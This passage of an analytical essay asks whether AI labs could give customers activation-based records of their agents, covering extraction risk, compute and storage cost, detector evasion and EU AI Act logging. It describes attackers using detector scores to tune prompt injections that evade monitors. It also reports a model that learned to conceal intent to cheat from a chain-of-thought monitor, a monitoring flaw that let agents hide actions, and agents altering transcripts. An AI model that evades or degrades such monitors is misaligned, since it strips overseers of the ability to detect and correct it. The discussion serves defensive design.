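One reply to the intellectual-property objection is that J-lens readouts would not expose a secret technique, because Anthropic has already published the method. The company released open-source code and helped Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, build a demonstration on open-weight models. Later papers such as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) restate the formula.

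But the formula doesn't contain Claude's J matrices, which only someone with Claude's weights can compute, so publishing the code reveals none of what a running log of Claude's scores would. Gurnee and colleagues did publish some readouts from Claude, including an interactive display of the top-ranked word at each position and layer of a short prompt. Anthropic evidently considered those examples safe to share. They support sharing top words more than sharing full scores, and a few prompts reveal much less than a permanent feed would.

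Labs could also rely on their contracts, which forbid customers from using the service to build competing models. That ban should deter a bank or hospital that has given its real name and depends on the lab. It does little to stop someone who opens an account under a false name or steals the log from a customer. A security vendor that collected logs from many businesses would be a particularly attractive target for thieves.

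The lab would also have to prove that a competitor broke the contract. Finlayson and colleagues found that every model can produce only certain rankings, so if somebody leaked the weights, a lab could use a few sufficiently long rankings to test whether they are genuine. The test wouldn't identify a distilled copy, because its weights are entirely different. Even a single further training step on Pythia 70M left none of the full rankings they tested matching. Trade-secret law might offer another remedy, but the lab would still need evidence of copying.

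Detecting extraction while it happens would avoid some of these problems. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It compares batches of 1,500 queries with a sample of past, legitimate traffic. An encoder turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector measures how much the batch as a whole differs from the past traffic. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 95% of the differences between legitimate batches.

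Across 14 pairs of attack and normal queries, the detector caught every batch that contained only attack queries. It caught 93.7% of batches when a tenth of the queries came from the attacker, but only 59% when a twentieth did. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate batches, so a lab that checked 100,000 legitimate batches a day would have about 300 false alarms to investigate. The number could be higher, because the legitimate test queries came from the same datasets as the queries used to set the threshold. A company that starts using its agent for a new kind of work might be flagged as an attacker.

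This kind of detection works best against distillation, where the copier usually needs many queries chosen to cover the abilities it wants. It works poorly against the leak from full J-lens scores, because Liu and colleagues look for unusual queries, while the linear algebra works on any sufficiently varied text. A customer could let its agent process invoices as usual, save the scores the lab sent, and calculate the model's width without submitting a suspicious query.

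## What would it cost to produce and store?

Mitiga expected labs to object that running the J-lens at scale would take too much computing power. A lab would also have to move the data off its accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that run the model) and store it, without slowing other customers' requests. No frontier lab has published what such a feed would cost, but anyone can estimate the main quantities from a model's size.

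The estimates here use a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 50 billion active parameters (the weights it uses to process each token).

### Computing the signal

Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about:

2 × 50 billion = 100 billion operations per token

At each layer it reads, the J-lens multiplies the activation h by J, then multiplies the result by the output matrix W:

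- J · h takes 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 0.13 billion operations
- W · (J · h) takes 2 × 8,192 × 150,000 ≈ 2.46 billion operations

Together they take about 2.6 billion operations, so reading one layer adds 2.6% to the work of producing a token. Skipping the noisy first third of the layers and reading the other 40 adds about 104%, roughly doubling the work. With the same amount of added computation, a customer could have a second model of the same size read everything the agent writes. The true percentage would be lower in long sessions, because the estimate for the forward pass leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier text.

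Sending only the top five words would save almost no computation, because the lab has to score all 150,000 tokens to find the top five. The lab can avoid most of this work if the customer chooses the concepts in advance. It then calculates each concept's J-lens vector once and stores it. Scoring 200 concepts takes 200 × 2 × 8,192 ≈ 3.3 million operations, which adds about 0.003% per layer, or 0.13% for all 40 layers. Running a simple probe takes about as much computation as scoring one concept.

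A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features would add 1.6% to the agent's computation for each layer, somewhat less than the full J-lens. Natural language autoencoders require far more computation, because each token the verbalizer writes takes about as much work as a token from the agent. Writing a 200-token description of every activation would multiply the total computation by about 200. Writing descriptions of that length for just 50 chosen tokens in a million-token session would add 1%.

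### What labs say their own probes cost

The labs' published figures also suggest that probes cost very little to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google's best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

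Labs often combine a probe with a more expensive classifier. In one version of Google's system, the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of all cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error margins were wide. Anthropic ran a similar system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month, and the probe sent about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that this system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Nearly all of the added computation comes from the second classifier, so the probe alone should add much less than 1%.

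These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders can't check them against a bill. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) gives an overhead of 0.1% for a simple probe but describes the number as illustrative, because Anthropic would not disclose the true costs "for commercial reasons". Still, the conclusion that probes add little overhead doesn't depend on the exact number, since the arithmetic for the hypothetical model gives a figure far below 0.1%.

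Building a good probe costs more than running one. Google's researchers tested probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts, and a simple probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of them. A probe trained on long prompts missed about 1%, but the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The team eventually designed probes that could be trained on short prompts and still worked on long ones. Agents often run for a long time, so a lab selling prompt-injection scores would also need probes that work on long inputs and are affordable to train.

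### Moving the data without slowing other customers

Raw activations require no extra arithmetic, because the model computes them anyway. The difficulty is copying them from the accelerator's own memory to the rest of the server, over a connection much slower than that memory. If the accelerator waits for each copy to finish, every request it is handling is delayed.

Recording can also slow a model down by disabling a shortcut. On Nvidia chips, serving software prepares a fixed sequence of operations, called a CUDA graph, and replays it for every token. A recording tool that runs ordinary Python code at each layer interrupts that sequence. In one developer's tests, published as *ProbeX*, a safety probe added almost nothing to the time per token when the CUDA graph stayed on. With the graph off, the time rose by 194% on the serving program vLLM and by 76% on another, SGLang. The tests handled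 one request at a time, and nobody appears to have reviewed them.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a way to avoid the wait. The server quickly copies each activation to a spare area of accelerator memory and continues running the model. In the background, one program moves the copies to the server's main memory, and another sorts them, compresses them and writes them to disk. Goodfire used this method to collect activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Each eight-GPU machine handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines could finish in about six hours.

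Goodfire is a vendor describing its own engineering. Its task was also easier than recording a live agent, because it ran finished text through the model, which can read many tokens at once. An agent also has to write new tokens one by one, and CUDA graphs matter most during that slower stage. Goodfire didn't support CUDA graphs because it didn't need them.

Goodfire still had to track carefully which text each activation came from, because serving software combines tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and splits long prompts across several batches. At a frontier lab, those requests may belong to different customers, so a sorting mistake could send one company's record to another.

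Caching can also leave gaps in the record. An agent typically resends its whole history at each step, and the server saves time by reusing results it has already computed for the repeated text. The model computes no new activations for those tokens, so a probe can't score them again. To avoid gaps, the lab would have to save the earlier scores with the cached results.

The best independent measurements come from Yu, Xiong and colleagues at the University of Maryland. Their 2026 paper, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describes a recording tool that copies data in the background. They tested it mainly on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Recording the activations from every layer slowed batch jobs by 1.0–3.3% and slowed responses to a moderate stream of live requests by about 6% on average. The tool also took up memory, which in one configuration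 reduced the number of requests the GPU could handle at once from 124 to 116.

When the researchers recorded at 325 points in the model, including its attention patterns, the connection could not keep up, and jobs took 575–726% longer. Letting the tool skip some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test. A lab could avoid slowing down its other customers by dropping part of the record when its servers are busy, but an attack during a busy period might then be missing from the log.

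### Why estimates for IBM's tool differ so much

Estimates of the overhead from IBM's vLLM-Hook, a free plug-in that records activations from models running on vLLM, range from very low to very high. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports a demonstration in which an 8-billion-parameter model took 1.060 seconds to answer without any security check, 1.072 seconds (1% longer) with a prompt-injection detector that read its internal state, and 1.153 seconds (9% longer) with a second call to the language model as the detector. In IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*, Ko says the tool has "almost no additional cost".

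Yu and colleagues at Maryland tested an early version of vLLM-Hook and called it unusable for live requests. Even at one request a second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive as it did without recording. Both groups have an interest in the result, since Ko and Chen develop vLLM-Hook and Yu's team was presenting a competing tool. The groups also tested different tasks, since Yu's team recorded every layer, while IBM's detector uses only selected parts of the model.

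IBM has since changed the design. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version keeps CUDA graphs on by default and adds "only a small decoding overhead". It also warns that recording too many internal states can significantly slow the service. The dispute therefore reflects how much each test recorded, and how well the software did it, more than whether recording has to be slow.

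vLLM-Hook works only with open-weight models, so customers of Claude or GPT can't install it themselves. The labs run their own serving software, and the overhead there could be different.

### Storing the record

At two bytes per number, the raw activations from one layer of the hypothetical model take up 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB, per token. All 60 layers take up about 1 MB per token. An agent session of a million tokens would produce about 16 GB from one layer or 1 TB from all of them. Goodfire's collection came to about 33 TB for 3 billion tokens, or 11 KB per token after compression, so the estimate for one layer is realistic.

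The table applies the same arithmetic to each form of the record. It assumes that a sparse autoencoder has 50 active features per token and that a written description is about 1 KB. It leaves out timestamps and other labels, which could take up more space than the smallest scores.

| Form of the record | Extra computation | Size per token | Size per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, 1 layer | None | 16 KB | 16 GB |
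| Raw activations, 60 layers | None | 1 MB | 1 TB |
| Full J-lens scores, 1 layer | 2.6% | 300 KB | 300 GB |
| Full J-lens scores, 40 layers | 104% | 12 MB | 12 TB |
| Top five J-lens words, 40 layers | 104% | 800 bytes | 800 MB |
| Sparse autoencoder features, 1 layer | 1.6% | 300 bytes | 300 MB |
| Twenty concept scores, 1 layer | 0.0003% | 40 bytes | 40 MB |
| One probe score | 0.00002% | 2 bytes | 2 MB |
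| Natural language autoencoder, every token | About 20,000% | 1 KB | 1 GB |
| Alert | Same as the detector behind it | Nothing unless it fires | Usually a few KB |

Full J-lens scores take up 18 times as much space as the activations they come from, because the model's vocabulary is much larger than the width of its activations. A lab that wanted the full scores would do better to save the activations and calculate the scores later.

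Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these million-token sessions a day and keeps each record for 30 days. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all 60 layers would cost about $590,000 a month. One layer would cost about $10,000, and twenty concept scores would cost $24.

Writing to disk can also slow the model, but probably not by much. In one test by Yu and colleagues, saving the data to a database on disk increased a job's running time from 384 to 403 seconds, or about 5%.

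### Ways to reduce the cost

A lab could keep a detailed record of one session in a hundred, which would cut the average cost by 99%. These records would help a customer estimate how often a detector raises false alarms. They would be less useful for investigating incidents, because the lab usually wouldn't have recorded the session in question.

Recording only around tool calls suits agents better. If a million-token session contains 500 tool calls and the lab records the 20 tokens before each one, it records 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the session. Raw activations from all 60 layers then shrink from 1 TB to about 10 GB, and a full J-lens reading of 40 layers adds about 1% to the computation instead of 104%.

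IBM's tool can already capture activations for only the last token. *vLLM.hook* reports that this is much faster than capturing them all, and that the delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a probe reads the last token's activations just before an agent acts and estimates the probability that the next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. This is very close to what Mitiga wants.

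The drawback is that the most revealing tokens may come earlier, while the agent is reading the planted text. A lab could run low-compute probes on everything the agent reads and take compute-heavy readings only for the tokens around a high probe score.

Labs could also compute the record only when a customer asks for it. The text of a million-token session is only a few megabytes, and the lab can run it through the model again to recover the activations. At the speed Goodfire reports, this would take a little over a minute on one eight-GPU machine, though a very long conversation would probably run more slowly than Goodfire's documents. Replaying the few sessions that get investigated would be much cheaper than storing a terabyte for every session.

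A replay depends on an intact transcript, and it can't provide a warning while the agent is running. Combining live probe scores with replays on request would allow both live warnings and later examination at low cost, as long as the lab commits to keeping old models available long enough.

The least expensive data to provide would be the scores a lab already computes for its own monitoring, since passing them on would add almost no computation. OpenAI's activation classifiers produce such scores, as do probes at Google. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* says its findings informed the use of misuse probes in the version of Gemini that the public uses. A lab would have to train new probes to detect hijacked agents, but it could then run them alongside the existing ones at very little extra cost.

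The follow-up questions that Hollinsworth and colleagues put to their agents would take more compute than a passive reading. If each question and its two possible answers take 50 tokens, the questions for 500 tool calls would add 25,000 tokens, or 2.5%, to a million-token session. That is much more overhead than an ordinary probe adds but far less than a full J-lens log does.

### Who would pay?

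A lab could charge by the token for internal records, as it does for hidden reasoning. It could also provide them free and have customers pay for storage, as Anthropic does with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Paying for storage would encourage customers to choose compact forms instead of requesting all 60 layers.

Probe scores, concept scores and alerts cost so little to run that a lab might not charge separately for them. A customer might even save money if the scores replaced a text monitor, as Rakuten reportedly did with its probes. Cost is a much stronger objection to a continuous J-lens log from many layers, which could double the computation for each token. Accelerators can't serve other customers while they produce the log, so a lab short of computing capacity might refuse to provide it even to a customer willing to pay.

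Engineering is the largest remaining cost for the compact forms, and the hardest to estimate. The Maryland team wrote about 11,000 lines of code for a tool that supports two serving programs and a range of open-weight models. A frontier lab would also have to reliably keep customers' data separate, document the format, answer questions about strange scores, and update its probes whenever it released a model. Most of that work would cost the same for ten customers as for ten thousand, so a lab might reasonably decline to build the feed for Mitiga alone but agree if many large customers asked for the same scores.

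## Would attackers, or the models themselves, learn to evade it?

The last objection Mitiga predicted was that attackers would study the feed to learn how to evade detection. Mitiga did not say which attackers, and many would never see the feed. The objection is strongest when the person under suspicion also receives the record. A model could also adapt to the record without reading it, if its training rewards a clean record.

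### Who would see the record?

An attacker who hides instructions in a web page for a company's agent to follow never sees that agent's record, because the lab sends it to the company. The attacker sees only whether the attack worked, for example when a stolen customer list arrives by email. Attackers can already see that today, so the record gives them no direct help. They would learn more if the company's software reacted visibly, for example by returning a supplier's document with the message "rejected: prompt injection".

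The same attacker could also open an account, build a similar agent, give it the planted text and read the record before attacking anyone. This rehearsal is useful only if the lab runs the same detector for every customer. Rehearsal is the main way the feed could help outsiders, and a lab could make it harder by vetting the customers who receive the record.

Exposing the record matters most when the account holder wants to misuse the model, because the record describes that person's own requests. But labs already have separate classifiers for misuse. Mitiga is asking about agents that stray or get hijacked, so a lab could leave those classifiers out of the feed. Keeping misuse information out is easy with alerts and probe scores, because each covers one property. It is much harder with J-lens words, because the same readout could contain "injection" for one prompt and "weapon" for another,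 and raw activations contain everything the misuse classifiers take as input.

Large companies already have some protection against misuse by their own staff, because an employee who asks the company's agent for help with a cyberattack normally can't open the security team's logs.

A thief who stole a customer's API key could read the scores if the lab returned them with each answer, as OpenAI does with its content-safety scores. If the lab sent them to a separate system instead, the thief would need a second set of credentials. A thief with both sets could check whether the customer had noticed the intrusion.

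The model normally can't see the record either. It computes the activations, but nobody feeds the resulting scores back to it. An agent with access to the company's logging system could read the scores, though, and might alter them, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did with their transcripts. The customer can prevent this by storing the record where the agent's credentials don't work, but that doesn't help if the record influences the model's training.

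### What attackers learn from feedback

Suppose a detector misses 10% of harmful attempts, and an attacker makes ten different ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The attacker needs the record to find out which attempt raised no alert, and can then use it again.

Scores help an attacker more than alerts do because they also show how close a failed attempt came to evading the detector. If the detector raises an alert at 0.5 and two attempts score 0.97 and 0.81, both trigger an alert, but the scores show the attacker that the second was less suspicious, so they can keep whatever changed. An alert provides at most one bit of information per attempt, while a score to two decimal places can provide more than six. Per-token scores would also show which passage looked suspicious, and J-lens words would hint at what the model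 had recognised.

People who study a monitor that reads activations can sometimes find ways to evade it, so labs can't assume that a detector is robust just because it reads a model's internal state.

Delay also slows an attacker. If results arrive every hour instead of every ten seconds, an attacker can make only 24 successive adjustments in a day instead of 8,640. The attacker could still try many versions at once, and an account holder could match each result to an attempt because OpenAI's alerts identify the response concerned. A lab could send daily totals instead, but these would be almost useless to an investigator. Even an hour's delay would stop an honest customer from holding a tool call while checking an alert. Restricting who gets fast, detailed results is therefore better than delaying them for everybody.

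Labs already give attackers some feedback whenever they block an answer, but a monitor that silently notifies staff gives them none. Sharing the monitor's findings would therefore reveal more than sharing the findings of a classifier whose decisions users can already see.

### The argument over publishing detection rules

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. Security engineers have generalized this into the principle that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret.

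Some security companies apply the principle to detection. Elastic, which sells search and intrusion-detection software, opened a public collection of rules for security logs in 2020. It later published every rule and signature its endpoint product uses to block threats on customers' computers. Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* argues that customers need to see how the product works to find and cover its gaps. The company expects attackers to obtain the rules anyway, by extracting them from a computer that runs the software or by trial and error.

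A few days after Elastic made an endpoint product generally available, a researcher unpacked and decoded some of its files, as Elastic acknowledged on its forum. Elastic also offers bounties to researchers who find ways around its detection rules, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Security operations*.

Elastic tries to write rules that remain useful after attackers have read them. One rule detects network connections made by MSBuild, a Microsoft tool for compiling software. An attacker who knows about the rule can avoid it only by not using MSBuild to make network connections. Elastic says it generally prefers rules about attackers' behaviour to signatures of particular tools. Its rule files can also include known false positives and advice on investigating an alert, which customers of an AI lab would want too.

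Elastic benefits commercially from this openness, because customers who like its rules may pay for the software that runs them. But its argument about customers' needs applies well to AI agents. A company can't tell what its other controls must catch if it doesn't know what the lab's detector was designed to find. The lab could provide much of that information without publishing the detector, by stating which property each probe covers, how the lab tested the probe and how often the probe was wrong.

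The argument that attackers will get the rules anyway is weaker for probes, because a lab can keep them on its own servers, while Elastic's rules have to run on customers' computers. Attackers could still use trial and error, but the lab would see their attempts and could close their accounts.

Companies that fight spam and payment fraud have better reasons for secrecy, because criminals can change the signals these companies look for and still commit the crime. A spammer can send thousands of slightly different messages to their own mailbox and see which ones reach the inbox. If the email provider also published the weight its filter gave to each phrase, the spammer could remove the phrases that counted against the message and keep the offer. A fraudster who knew that a bank checks payments above £500 could make several payments of £499.

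Apache SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, publishes its rules and the points it assigns to each. It can also learn from an organisation's own mail, and outsiders can't download what it learns.

A probe is more like a spam filter than a cipher. Someone who knows how a good cipher works still has to guess the key, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. A probe has no key separate from its weights, and its score changes gradually as the input changes, so the score can show an attacker whether a change helped. The owner of a stolen key can make it useless by replacing it, perhaps in seconds, but a lab that replaces a probe has to train and test another one. If it uses the same examples, the new probe may have the same blind spots.

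Probes may also rely on clues that attackers can easily change, such as the mentions of passwords and logins that influenced one of the Barclays probes. An attacker might be able to steal data without mentioning either. A rule that stops an agent from sending customer records outside the company is closer to Elastic's ideal, because an attacker who wants the records has to move them somehow. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason not to rely on a secret probe alone, but it doesn't mean a lab must publish the probe's scores.

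### What secrecy still protects

Anthropic's J-lens code is public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open-weight model. An attacker can run such a model privately and test, as many times as they like, whether a planted instruction makes "injection" appear in the J-lens output.

An attacker who tests an instruction on an open-weight model can't learn from this how Claude would react to it. Claude's J matrices are private, and so are the concepts, layers and thresholds Anthropic would choose for a detector. Nanda's mixed results on Qwen suggest that readings don't carry over exactly from one model to another. We don't know how often an attack that leaves no trace on an open-weight model would also leave none on Claude.

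Withholding the feed therefore mainly keeps attackers from checking whether their evasion works on Claude itself. If they saw only alerts, they would learn whether each attempt was detected. Full J-lens scores or raw activations would help them much more, because they could measure where their practice model differs from Claude and correct for it.

Whatever attackers learn would eventually go out of date, because OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model. An attacker who has studied the old classifiers has to start testing again when the lab releases a new model. Some of the knowledge might still be useful, especially if the lab reuses the same training examples.

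### When training rewards a clean record

A model can become harder to monitor without anyone attacking it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, automated graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a suspicious record lowers the score, the model can improve its score either by not misbehaving or by misbehaving without producing the signs the grader checks for.

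In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers saw a model learn to evade a monitor that read its chain of thought. They trained the model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and lowered its score when the monitor found an intention to cheat. A little of this training helped. With more of it, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about its intention, so the monitor could no longer catch it.

This experiment was on text, but researchers have broader worries about such training. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. By September 2026, OpenAI was keeping the chain of thought away from automated graders. That month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any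 frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of this documentation, so making the chain of thought harder to monitor would weaken the company's own evidence that its models are safe.

AI labs have struggled to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of some recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes.

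OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood's reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But OpenAI's tests could have missed a rare change, such as a model learning not to mention a harmful goal that it used to mention once in a thousand attempts. Nobody knows how much weak pressure a model can undergo before such changes appear. The reviewer also said that training on final answers can affect the reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough.

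Written reasoning has become less dependable for other reasons too. OpenAI measures "controllability", the share of cases in which a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. High controllability is bad for monitoring. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 1.7% and 16.1%.

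Studies disagree about how reinforcement learning affects controllability. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an earlier study in which one common form reduced controllability more than tenfold. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, along with training on text written by other models, can increase it. Better base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the same (Mills, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

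These findings strengthen the case for an internal record. In some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, the model only called tools and wrote no reasoning for a text monitor to read, but it still computed activations for every token of those tool calls. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative. If labs come to depend on activations, training that made activations misleading would do more harm than it would today.

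### Training can change the J-space

Anthropic has already changed what appears in the J-space, using a method it calls counterfactual reflection training. The researchers interrupted a model partway through a task, asked it to reflect on its decisions, and trained it on what it should reply, but never on how to carry out the task. They theorized that the model reasons with representations of things it might say, so changing what it might say should change its reasoning even when nobody interrupts it.

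The model then behaved dishonestly less often in Anthropic's tests, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space while it worked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing these new concepts largely reversed the improvement, so the better behaviour depended on them.

It is encouraging that the record and the behaviour improved together in this experiment. But the experiment also shows that training can fill the J-space with reassuring words without directly training the behaviour they describe. A different training method might add the words but not change the behaviour. Anthropic could test for this by removing the concepts and seeing whether the behaviour changed, but a customer with only a log of J-lens words could not.

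The experiment did not test whether a model can learn to keep harmful intentions out of its J-space. It may be able to, because well-practised behaviour may run outside the J-space. Punishing a model whenever "fraud" appeared there could encourage it to commit fraud without that representation.

Claude does not appear able to keep a concept out of its J-space when asked. When researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept was weaker there than when they told Claude to think about it, but much stronger than when they hadn't mentioned it. "Damn" and "failure" often appeared as well. The test only covered instructions, though, and a long training run could teach a model to do things it can't do on request.

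### Could customers create the same pressure?

A customer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on the customer's own tasks) could create this pressure. Lowering the model's training score for each alert would repeat OpenAI's experiment with activations in place of text. A lab that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers could withhold the record during that process.

Filtering training examples is harder to prevent. Suppose a company collects 1,000 agent sessions, and the agent cheats in 20 of them. The detector catches 15, so the company deletes those and trains the model on the other 985. The share of sessions that contain cheating falls from 2% to about 0.5%, but the five that remain are all ones the detector missed. If the company repeats this many times, the remaining cheating may increasingly be the kind the detector misses.

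Choosing between finished agents creates much less pressure to evade detection. A company might test eight sets of instructions and deploy the one that produces the fewest alerts. This doesn't change the model's weights, and an undetectable form of misbehaviour is unlikely to emerge by chance among only eight options. An automated system that tried 100,000 sets of instructions would be more worrying.

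Customers could also give labs a reason to weaken their detectors. If businesses compared models by their number of alerts, a lab could lose sales because its detector was more sensitive than a competitor's. It could respond by making the model safer, but raising the alert threshold would be easier. Training the model against the detector would be worse, because it would reduce the number of alerts and also give everyone less reason to trust them. A lab that gives customers alerts should therefore publish the measured error rates of its thresholds, so that customers don't assume fewer alerts mean better behaviour.

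Training doesn't have to make a model less readable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here Y is the output, C is the chain of thought, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the reasoning. The method uses no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. In models they had not altered this way, it also helped probes predict unsafe responses. These results are a reason to distinguish training a model to be readable from training it to look innocent. However,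 they come from research models, and the reward applies to text.

### Keeping some detectors private

A lab could address both risks by giving customers one set of detectors and keeping another for itself. An attacker who learned to avoid the customers' detectors might still trigger the private ones. Training that pushed a model to produce clean customer records would not reward it for evading private detectors that the lab kept out of training.

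The benefit depends on how different the two sets are. In this illustration, each detector misses 10% of ordinary attacks:

| Situation | Attacks the customer detector misses | Share of those the private detector also misses | Attacks that avoid both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker has studied neither, and their errors are independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| The attacker can always avoid the customer detector, and the private one works differently | 100% | 10% | 10% |
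| The attacker can always avoid the customer detector, and the private one is similar | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a lab shouldn't just train the same probe twice. It could train the second probe on different examples or a different layer, or combine a probe with a monitor that reads text and tool calls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several protections, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. The same reasoning would apply to dividing detectors into public and private sets, though OpenAI does not say that it does this.

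This division works only with the more compact forms of the record. A lab can provide alerts or scores from one probe without revealing another. If it provides raw activations from the layer that its private probe reads, customers can train their own probes on them and may end up with one similar to the lab's. Full J-lens scores have much the same problem, because they may preserve most of the activation.

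Private detectors also become less private when the lab acts on what they find. If the lab blocks an answer, the user learns that something detected it. The lab can delay closing a misuser's account, which makes it harder to work out which request caused the closure. But it can't reasonably delay if a private detector finds that an attacker has hijacked a bank's agent. Protecting the bank is then more important than protecting the detector, and someone at the lab could warn the bank without explaining how the lab found out.

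The private set would be particularly useful for measuring the effects of training. If customers' alerts and the private detectors' findings both fell by about half after an update, the model had probably improved. If only the customers' alerts fell, the model might have learned to avoid triggering them. The lab could not use the private findings to choose between versions of the model, because doing so would gradually make them another training target. Even with that precaution, training against one set of detectors could change the activations that both sets read, so the comparison could miss some problems.

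Outside experts can inspect detectors that are kept private from customers. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators thus found serious problems without publishing instructions for exploiting them. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

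OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Under the agreements, assessors can access monitoring systems when they need to for an assessment. An assessor with that access could compare a customer-facing detector with a private one after each update and publish whether their results had diverged, without revealing how either works.

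## What do privacy law, AI law and contracts require?

No EU or US law appears to give business customers a right to records of a model's internal state, and none appears to forbid labs from providing them. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring one, because it obliges some companies to log what their AI systems do and their suppliers to help. Data protection law limits how much detail a lab can sensibly share, since the records may contain guesses about people that nobody wrote down.

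### Do the AI Act's logs include activations?

The Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that compares suppliers' prices would probably not count as high-risk, and many businesses that run agents therefore have no duty under the Act to log them.

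The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

The Act divides most of the duties between providers and deployers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer as one who uses such a system. A bank that built a credit-assessment agent on a lab's model would probably be both, and the lab would be its supplier.

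| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| Article 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions, including how to collect and interpret the logs |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs |
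| Article 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Lab that supplies a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it |
| Article 78 | Authorities and others applying the Act | Protect the trade secrets they receive |

Articles 53 and 78 have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The others apply from the postponed dates.

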